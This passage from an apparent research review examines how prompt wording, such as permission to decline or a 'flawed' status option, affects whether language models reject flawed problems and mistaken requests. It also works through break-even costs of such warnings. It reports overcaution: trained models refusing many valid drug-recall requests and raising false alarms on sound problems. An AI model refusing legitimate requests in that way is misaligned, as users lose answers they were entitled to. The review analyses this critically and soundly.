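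Models can find errors in text that someone else supplies. In Yang and Wang's test with 21 faulty worked solutions, 13 models together detected 261 of 273 errors and identified the correct step in 259 of those cases. They rejected only 55% of flawed problems when given no warning. But the worked solutions came with a request to find errors, so the difference could be due entirely to the request rather than to who wrote the text. Yang and Wang planned follow-up tests of self-correction, which might have helped to separate these two explanations, but did not run them.

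## Does permission to decline, or a "flawed" answer option, help?

Permission to decline makes many models object more often, but the effect depends heavily on the wording and the model. It had almost no effect on several models from 2024. In the clearest recent result, three Claude models rejected fewer than half of the flawed mechanics problems when the answer form offered "solved" or "cannot solve", but almost all of them when the second option was "flawed", with a space to name the defect.

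Unlike an instruction to check, permission gives the model no extra task. A user who adds "check the figures first" to the F1 question wants the model to compare the percentages, while adding "you may say that the question has no answer" only makes an objection acceptable. Permission should therefore help a model that has noticed the conflict but would otherwise answer anyway, and do little for one that never compared the figures. It may also make a model more likely to object to any problem, so a test of permission needs to include valid problems. In practice, permission and check instructions overlap, because any mention of possible flaws gives the model a reason to look for them.

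### A hint for models that cannot answer

The hint that Ahn and colleagues added to the solve prompt in FaultyScience does little more than permit the model to decline. It begins "If you cannot answer due to issues in the question". Adding it closed between 14% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 35% (Qwen2.5-72B) of the gap between the solve prompt and the direct question.

The opening words of the hint probably explain much of this, because they limit the hint to questions the model cannot answer, and a model can produce an answer to almost anything. The F1 question supplies both numbers the formula needs, so a model that takes the hint literally has no reason to mention the accuracy. The same applies to the question that equates quenching with tempering but asks about enthalpy. The direct question has no such condition and requires a yes or no.

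This explanation is plausible but untested, because Ahn and colleagues categorised GPT-4's failures under the plain solve prompt, not the hint. They also scored disclosed repairs strictly, which may hide some of the hint's effect. A fairer test of permission would tell the model that it may call a question invalid even when it could calculate an answer.

### Permission to reject a mistaken medical request

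Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, told models more plainly that they could decline. They asked models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug (such as Tylenol) had new side effects and that they should take the generic version (acetaminophen) instead. The advice makes no sense, because both names refer to the same drug.

(A brand can have a contaminated batch, or inactive ingredients that the generic lacks, so such a warning could occasionally be right. But nothing in the request pointed to a cause of that kind.)

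The test covered 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, and five models from 2023 and 2024. Members of the same team had earlier found that these models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. A lack of knowledge about the drugs is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although matching names on request is itself a kind of prompted recognition.

Each model received the request in four versions: on its own, with explicit permission to reject it, with a prompt to recall how the brand and generic names relate, and with both additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether they rejected the request and whether they explained the flaw. Two human reviewers checked 50 of its decisions and disagreed with one. The table gives rejections out of 50 for three of the versions.

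| Model | Request alone | With permission | With permission and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | some increase | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | little change | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | little change | at least 33 |

When given permission to decline, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went from never rejecting the request to rejecting it more than 60% of the time. The permission contained no information about the drugs, so these two models must already have had much of the information they needed to object. In the remaining cases, they still wrote the letter.

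Llama 3 70B, by contrast, already rejected 21 requests without permission, and permission alone made little difference. Adding the recall prompt as well raised the number to 46. Its main difficulty seems to have been connecting the fact to the request, which permission can't fix.

The recall prompt on its own helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B most. In their discussion, Chen and colleagues credit the recall prompt with the 47 rejections by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but those figures come from the version that added both the recall prompt and permission to decline. Permission alone produced about two thirds as many.

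The recall prompt also goes well beyond permission. It is a very specific instruction to check, because it directs the model to the one fact that undermines the request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach doesn't scale, because somebody has to know in advance which fact matters. A patient who knew that Tylenol is acetaminophen would have no reason to ask for the letter.

The four versions were not tested on sensible requests, such as a letter about a drug that regulators really had recalled. The results therefore can't show whether permission made the models better at recognising mistaken requests or just more willing to refuse.

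A follow-up experiment gives some reason to worry. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B to object even when a request included neither permission to decline nor the recall prompt. They used 300 examples, each pairing a plain request with the reply a GPT model had given when it had both. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100 and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99.

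The researchers then gave the trained models 20 valid requests, including real drug recalls and government announcements. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive rejection, because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. But refusing a quarter or two fifths of valid requests is a serious drawback, and those refusals were still wrong even with an explanation.

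### Questions with no correct option

Some prompts forbid any reply that could contain an objection. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions whose options were all wrong. In one question, the options for 59 + 63 were 117 and 123, although the sum is 122. The prompt included the instruction to respond "solely with A or B".

The researchers compared three versions of the prompt. One had no extra instruction, one added the sentence "The answer may not be in the options", and one ordered the model to choose exactly one option. A reply counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum. The table shows success rates on simple additions for some of the models, all tested in August 2024.

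| Model | Nothing added (%) | "The answer may not be in the options" (%) | Must choose one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 37 | 14 |
| o1-mini | 41.8 | 39 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.5 | 28 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 99 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.5 | 97.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 86.4 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.5 | 100 | 91.5 |

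GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered every question correctly when one of the options was right, so neither had trouble with the arithmetic. The sentence about missing answers made Claude object almost every time, when it had almost never done so before, but did not change how often GPT-4o objected.

The sentence is awkward as permission because it states that both options may be wrong but keeps the instruction to reply only with A or B. The two models evidently resolved this conflict differently.

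In one comparison, removing the order to answer A or B had a much larger effect than the hint. With nothing else added, the success rate was 9% when the prompt demanded A or B and 84% when it didn't. Surprisingly, adding the hint once the order was gone lowered the rate to 39%. Llama 3.1 405B, however, objected far more often when the prompt required it to choose an option than when the prompt didn't mention this. Small changes in wording had effects that would be hard to predict from their meaning.

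The exact percentages may also be unreliable. GPT-4o mini's rate with nothing added is 58% in the main results, but a separate count of its answers in the same setting gives 162 successes out of 1,530, or about 11%. A discrepancy of this size is still much too small to explain the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.1% and 99%.

Some models seem to have picked a wrong option despite having what they needed to object. When asked for step-by-step working, Claude 3 Haiku added 59 and 63, got 122, and then chose 123. In another test, the numbers in the answer options were replaced with unrelated words such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time. Their failure to object in that test can't be explained by difficulty in seeing that the options were wrong.

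GPT-4o did decline to pick an option in another test. Góral and colleagues wrote 50 questions whose options were all unsafe or plainly wrong. One asked about household bleach and included mixing it with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, as an option. GPT-4o declined 88% of these questions with no added instruction, 98% with the hint and 68% when told it had to choose. Its safety training may explain why it declined more often here than in the arithmetic test, since wrong sums are harmless. Unlike in that test, the hint made it decline more often and the order to choose made it decline less often, as expected.

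### Did training or size make the difference?

Góral and colleagues compared some models before and after instruction tuning. With nothing added to the prompt, the success rate on additions fell from 99% to 16% for Qwen2-Math-7B, from 41% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 80% to 39% for Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate fell from 92% to 12%, but a version trained further with reinforcement learning scored 100%.

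The researchers infer that training for helpfulness can weaken a model's critical judgment. That may be right, but the figures also have a simpler explanation. An untuned model mostly continues text and has had little training in following instructions such as "respond solely with A or B". If it writes 122 after the question, that counts as a success whether or not it compared the sum with the options.

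One published reply shows elements of both explanations. The untuned Qwen2-Math-7B correctly wrote that 122 was not among the options, then invented more quiz questions and answered them.

In either case, DeepSeekMath's final version had gone through instruction tuning and still recovered to succeed on every question, which shows that a model that follows instructions can also object. This fits the earlier evidence that what the training contains matters more than whether a model has had it.

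Góral and colleagues also report that larger models do better, but the pattern is less regular than they suggest. With the hint, the Llama models improved with size, from 0% to 86% to 100%. Without it, the largest model did worse than the middle one. Across families, size predicted very little, since the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath succeeded every time and GPT-4o almost never did. Larger Llama models seem to have been better at using permission, but not consistently better at objecting without it.

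### "Cannot solve" or "flawed"

The Claude models in Yang and Wang's experiment were always allowed to decline, because the form at the end of each reply had a status field that accepted "cannot solve". Yang and Wang tested the effect of changing this field without adding an instruction to check the problem.

The new form replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed". A model that chose "flawed" had to write a sentence naming the flaw. The form also had an entry for the type of defect, which could be missing data, contradictory data, physical impossibility, a false premise, or a mechanism (a structure that moves freely instead of carrying its load).

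Four models worked through the pairs of hard mechanics problems with each form. The table gives the results for the original form first, then the new one. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because Yang and Wang reached a usage limit.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid twins solved | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
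| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

In all 57 cases where a model's verdict changed, it accepted the flawed problem with the original form and rejected it with the new one. The changes are very unlikely to be due to chance for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve.

Sonnet 5's improvement looks slightly larger than it was because missing replies count as failures to reject. With the original form, it gave no reply to six of its 16 flawed problems and accepted the other ten.

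This is better evidence than the earlier nine-pair comparison of instruction and status field, because the two forms ran over the same periods. The runs did not alternate problem by problem, and a pause of about seven hours split them into two blocks, but the result holds when only pairs of replies from the same block are compared. For Opus 4.8, for example, 14 of 19 such problems changed from accepted to rejected, and none changed the other way.

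The new form also removed the difference between model versions. Opus 5 had rejected far more flawed problems than Opus 4.8 in the first round of tests, but both rejected all 30 when they could answer "flawed". Part of the apparent improvement between versions therefore depended on the form.

### Why the label might matter

Offering "flawed" as an answer lets a model report a contradiction in the problem without implying that it failed to solve it. "Cannot solve" suggests such a failure, which could matter a good deal when the model has found the flaw by solving a corrected version. In the example of the beam on a bed with the false gauge reading, a model that has calculated an uplift of 3.49 mm has done everything that a competent engineer could do with the loads. "Cannot solve" would suggest that the calculation was too hard, whereas "solved" at least fits the work the model has done.

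The first-round replies from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 fit this account, because both models had stated the flaw in every flawed problem they failed to reject. They had lacked a suitable way to report what they found, and the new form provided one.

The label can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rejected nearly every flawed problem with the new form, but they had not stated the flaw in most of their earlier misses, and a better label wouldn't help a model that hasn't found the flaw. Yang and Wang accept that the form may have prompted the models to check for flaws as well as report them. One likely reason is that the form lists defects.

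The experiment can't separate these influences because several things changed together: the label became "flawed", the list of defect types appeared, and the reason had to name a flaw, whereas before any reason would do. Asking for a specific reason might have a large effect by itself, since a model that has to name a contradiction must look for one.

A simple next step would be to change "cannot solve" to "flawed" and keep the rest of the form the same. If Opus 5 then rejected all 30 problems and Opus 4.8 still accepted most of them, the label would mainly affect how models report flaws, while the list and the request for a reason would be what makes models look for them.

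Nobody has classified the reasons in these newer replies either, so we know that Opus 4.8 put "flawed" in the status field 30 times, but not whether it named the right defect each time. It wasn't calling everything flawed, since it raised only two false alarms on 30 valid twins.

With the new form, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. False alarms explain little of this drop. Sonnet 5.5 raised no false alarms with the new form and still solved four fewer valid twins, so those losses must be wrong or missing answers. Opus 4.8 solved 25 valid twins in the first round, 24 in the second and 19 with the new form. The fall to 19 looks like more than ordinary variation, though each figure comes from a single run. Searching for defects may distract the models from the calculation, but the data don't show why the scores fell.

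### Refusals that are not recognition

gpt-oss-120b used "cannot solve" literally, to mean that it couldn't solve the problem. The only reason it gave for rejecting problems, whether flawed or valid, was that they were hard to calculate by hand. The prompt may have suggested this reason, because it told every model that no tools were available and that it had to do all the calculations itself.

The excuse was also true, since the model solved none of the valid problems. A user would much rather get an honest "cannot solve" than a wrong stress value for a turbine disc. But the benchmark counts the same refusal as a success on a flawed problem and a false alarm on a valid one.

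Across all 14 models in the first round, 275 of the 289 rejections of flawed problems named the planted flaw, 12 cited only the difficulty of the calculation and two claimed some other defect. Models that chose "cannot solve" were therefore usually reporting a flaw, which is evidence against any strong claim that they treat the phrase as an admission that they failed. These figures cover only rejections, though, so the label may still deter some models from rejecting a problem and lead them to answer a corrected version instead.

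Llama 3 8B's results in Chen and colleagues' drug experiment raise a similar doubt. Given permission and the recall prompt, it rejected 33 of the 50 requests without explaining what was wrong with them, up from one before. It may have recognised that the two names meant the same drug without saying so, or it may have treated the permission as a cue to refuse. The same weakness was less common in the training experiment, where 70 of the trained Llama's 99 rejections and 79 of GPT-4o-mini's 100 gave the correct reason.

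Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" doesn't prevent refusals of this kind, because a model that is merely stuck then has no accurate option to choose. When Yang and Wang's warned prompt offered only "solved" and "flawed", gpt-oss-120b rejected as many valid problems as before. Adding "cannot solve" as a third option would let software send flawed problems back to the user and difficult ones to a stronger model, but Yang and Wang did not test this.

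## When is a warning worth its cost?

A warning is worth using if the flaws it catches matter more than the valid solutions it loses, which depends heavily on how many of the problems are flawed. Opus 4.8 rejected far more flawed problems but solved fewer valid ones when the status field offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve". If a missed flaw is as bad as a lost solution, the new field is worth using for Opus 4.8 only when more than about 19% of the problems are flawed. If a missed flaw is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%. The same reasoning applies to a check instruction, permission to decline, or any other change meant to prompt objections.

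### Lost solutions and wrong answers

The most obvious harm from warnings is a false alarm, which leaves a user who had a sound problem without an answer. A model looking for defects may also get more valid problems wrong, which is harder to notice. In Yang and Wang's retest, Sonnet 5.5 gave no wrong answers to the valid twins with the original status field, but with the new one it had five wrong or missing replies. At least two of the five were wrong numbers marked as solved, because the whole retest had only nine missing or unreadable replies and six of those came from Sonnet 5. A wrong number marked as solved can do more harm than a false alarm.

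Warnings can also make replies longer or require a second call to the model. If many warnings are mistaken, readers may learn to ignore even the correct ones.

### The break-even share

The first two costs can go into a simple calculation. Let *p* be the share of problems that are flawed. Let *G* be the gain in rejection, meaning the increase in the share of flawed problems that the model rejects, and *L* the loss in solving, meaning the fall in the share of valid problems that it solves. Finally, let *k* be how many times worse a missed flaw is than a lost solution. For an average problem, the warning then gains *pkG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L*. The two are equal when

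p* = L / (L + kG)

The warning does more good than harm if the share of flawed problems is above *p\**. False alarms don't need a separate term, because *L* already counts valid problems that the model would have solved without the warning but now rejects.

The table applies the formula to the new status field and to the request to solve problems "with criticism", which Ma and colleagues tested on two small models. Those models' scores on flawed problems include half marks, so *G* isn't strictly a rejection rate for them.

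| Model and change | *G* (points) | *L* (points) | *p\** if *k* = 1 | *p\** if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, new status field | 10.0 | 13.3 | 57% | 12% |
| Sonnet 5, new status field (16 pairs) | 93.8 | 25.0 | 21% | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8, new status field | 70.0 | 16.7 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Opus 5, new status field | 60.0 | −6.7 | any share | any share |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, "with criticism" | 6.4 | 2.1 | 24% | 3.1% |
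| Qwen2.5-7B, "with criticism" | 23.3 | 1.4 | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Opus 5 solved two more valid problems with the new field than without it, so by these counts the field is worth adding however rare flawed problems are. Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, had few flaws left to catch and solved four fewer valid problems. GPT-5.5 had no flaws left to catch on the nine original pairs and solved three fewer valid problems, so the full warning could have no net benefit, whatever the share of flawed problems.

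Ma and colleagues call the small losses on valid problems acceptable, because in practice nobody can assume that a problem is correct. Whether that's right depends on the model. If 5% of problems are flawed, asking Qwen2.5-7B for criticism is worthwhile as long as missing a flaw is at least slightly worse than losing a solution to a valid problem. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, missing a flaw has to be about six times as bad.

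### What two or three problems can change

These percentages look more precise than they are. Sonnet 5.5's break-even share of 57% comes from rejecting three more flawed problems and solving four fewer valid ones with the new field. If it had solved two more valid problems with that field, the share would be 40%, and if it had solved three more, 25%. If it had rejected 29 flawed problems with the original field, as it did in one earlier run, the share would be 80%.

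Opus 4.8 gained 21 rejections, and three fewer would raise its break-even share only from 19% to 22%. But three more lost solutions would raise the share to 28%, and three fewer would lower it to 9%. When *k* is 10, the same changes in lost solutions give 3.7% and 0.9%, so the higher estimate is about four times the lower.

Opus 5 solved all 30 valid problems with the new field, but this doesn't rule out a loss in accuracy either. A model that fails 9% of such problems would still solve all 30 about 6% of the time. If the true loss were one problem in 30, the break-even share would be about 5% for *k* = 1.

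The warned prompt on the single-topic mechanics problems, which cover a wider range of flaws, gives another rough estimate of the break-even share. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, the warned prompt produced 88 extra rejections and four false alarms. If those false alarms were the only losses, the break-even share would be about 4% for *k* = 1. The true figure is higher if the warning also caused wrong answers, as the new status field seems to have done.

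### How bad is a missed flaw?

Experiments can't determine *k*, because it depends on how the answer is used. A student who gets a number for an impossible exercise wastes some time, and will probably find out when someone marks the work. An engineer who gets residual stresses for a turbine disc that would have burst may approve the spin test. For the engineer, *k* could easily be in the hundreds. Even Sonnet 5.5's loss would then be worth accepting if one problem in a hundred were flawed.

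The gain also depends on whether a person or a program reads the reply. In Opus 5's first run, the new field would have added seven rejections for software that reads only the status, but nothing for a person, because every reply already stated the flaw. A team should therefore count a change as a gain only if its own users or programs would notice it.

### Longer replies and extra calls

On PCBench's grade-school problems, the check instruction lengthened GPT-4.1's average reply to flawed problems from 304 tokens to 444 and shortened DeepSeek-R1's from 2,590 to 1,014. Flawed problems are usually the minority, though, so the instruction's effect on valid ones matters more for total token use. Li and colleagues didn't measure that effect. Their cost ratio divides the length of replies to flawed problems given with the instruction by the length of replies to valid problems given without it,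 so it mixes the effects of the flaw and the instruction. Ma and colleagues, and Yang and Wang, did use their prompts on valid problems, but neither paper reports how much longer the replies became.

Slightly longer replies to valid problems could cancel DeepSeek-R1's savings. It saved 1,576 tokens per flawed problem. If 5% of problems were flawed, 83 extra tokens on each valid problem, about 9% of its usual 956-token reply, would cancel the saving. If 1% were flawed, 16 extra tokens would be enough.

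A separate call that only judges the problem costs more, especially if the model has to solve the problem to find the flaw. In Yang and Wang's test, the models' median times per hard problem ranged from 40 to 616 seconds, including queueing. Yang and Wang don't rank the models by cost, but a second call could add several minutes.

A program could also avoid some of the lost solutions by making two calls, one with the new status field for the verdict and one with the original field for the solution. Based on the retest counts, Sonnet 5.5 would have rejected all 30 flawed problems and still solved 29 valid ones. Opus 4.8 would have lost at most two solutions to its two false alarms, instead of five. Its break-even share for *k* = 1 would fall from 19% to 9% or less, not counting the cost of the extra call. Nobody has tested this arrangement as a working system.

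If the extra call costs *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of one solution, the break-even share becomes

p* = (L + c) / (L + kG)

For Sonnet 5.5, this gives 1% if no solutions are lost, *k* = 10 and a call is worth 1% of a solution, compared with 12% for the single call.

An extra call to check for flaws makes most sense where flawed problems are common and an undetected one would do lasting damage. *Code2Math* (2026) describes such a system, in which one AI agent rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder and a second checks that each new problem is sound. The second agent is instructed to ignore whether the problem is interesting or hard and judge only whether it is broken.

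### How common are flawed problems?

Audits of well-known benchmarks have found errors in a third or more of the items, but many of those errors are in the answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level items in many subjects. It accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. An item could need revision when only its answer key or worked solution was wrong, so the 46% that were revised may include sound questions.

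One example concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task is to find the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The question is sound and the correct answer is 1, but the answer key gave a rate below 1. A chemistry question, however, was itself flawed, because the stated molecular masses were wrong and so the relation between the protein and lipid masses could not hold.

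Among the 1,832 questions that did not pass unchanged, fewer than 8% of the mathematics questions had a flawed or doubtful problem statement, and the figure was similar in biology and medicine. The share among all the mathematics questions must be lower still. In physics, the reviewers accepted only 30% of the statements as valid, but they marked most of the others as uncertain, not as wrong. Some of the defects were just errors of notation, which a model may still be able to interpret correctly.

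FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch AI then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together about 42% of the original set. Neither page separates errors in the problems from errors in the answers.

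The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* said that FrontierMath's first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had reported this. The problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula and thanked the writer.

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a training dataset of problems from a mathematics forum. Its prompt for filtering out invalid problems tells the model that more than 99% will be valid, and that it should answer "not invalid" if it is unsure. The 99% figure is part of the instruction and not a published measurement. This wording should make the model less ready to call a problem invalid, which should reduce false alarms but will also let more flawed problems through.

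None of these figures measures how often users send flawed problems to a model. Flaws are probably more common when an engineer combines drawings, gauge readings and half-remembered loads than when someone types in a textbook exercise that other people have checked. If the share of flawed problems is a few per cent, giving Sonnet 5.5 the new field in a single call is justified only if a missed flaw is far more than ten times as bad as a lost solution. For Opus 4.8, a factor of ten would probably be enough.

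### Why balanced tests flatter a warning

A test with one valid twin for every flawed problem measures *G* and *L* well, but its total score is misleading because half of its problems are flawed. On Yang and Wang's 60 problems, Opus 4.8 rejected 21 more flawed problems with the new field and solved five fewer valid ones, an apparent net gain of 16. If only 50 of 1,000 problems were flawed, it would, at the same rates, reject 35 more flawed problems and solve 158 fewer valid ones. The field would then be worth using only if a missed flaw were at least 4.5 times as bad as a lost solution.

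The share of flawed problems in the test also affects how reliable an objection looks. With the new field, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed problems and 2 of the 30 valid ones, so 94% of its objections were correct. At the same rates, 44% of its objections would be correct if only 5% of problems were flawed, and 13% if only 1% were. Users may well stop reading objections if seven in eight are wrong, and the gain would then be much less useful even though the model still rejected flawed problems.

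### Choosing a prompt

A team that wants to decide between two prompts could proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the problems that users actually send, and have someone who knows the subject count how many are flawed. This gives an estimate of *p*.
2. Agree on a value of *k*, or a range, before looking at any results.
3. Build a valid twin for each flawed problem. Write extra pairs if the sample contains too few flaws, keeping to the kinds of flaw that occur in it.
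4. Add many more valid problems with known answers. If flawed problems are rare, a small loss decides the matter, and 30 valid problems can't reveal a loss of 1%. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 300 successes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%.
5. Run both prompts several times on every problem, alternating between them.
6. Score joint success on each pair. A model that rejects everything scores zero, and so does one that never objects.
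7. Record the rejected flaws, false alarms and wrong answers separately, and calculate *p\** for each run. Adopt the warning if the estimated share of flawed problems is clearly above the whole range.

Joint success can't replace the last step, because it gives the flawed and the valid problem equal weight. Opus 4.8's joint successes rose from 8 to 19 of 30 with the new field, but the field would still do more harm than good where 5% of problems are flawed and *k* is 1.

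The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the service that provides it or the answer format changes, as Yang and Wang recommend. With Opus 5, for example, the run with the new field had 18 more rejections than the ordinary run made alongside it, but only seven, four or one more than the three earlier runs of the ordinary prompt.
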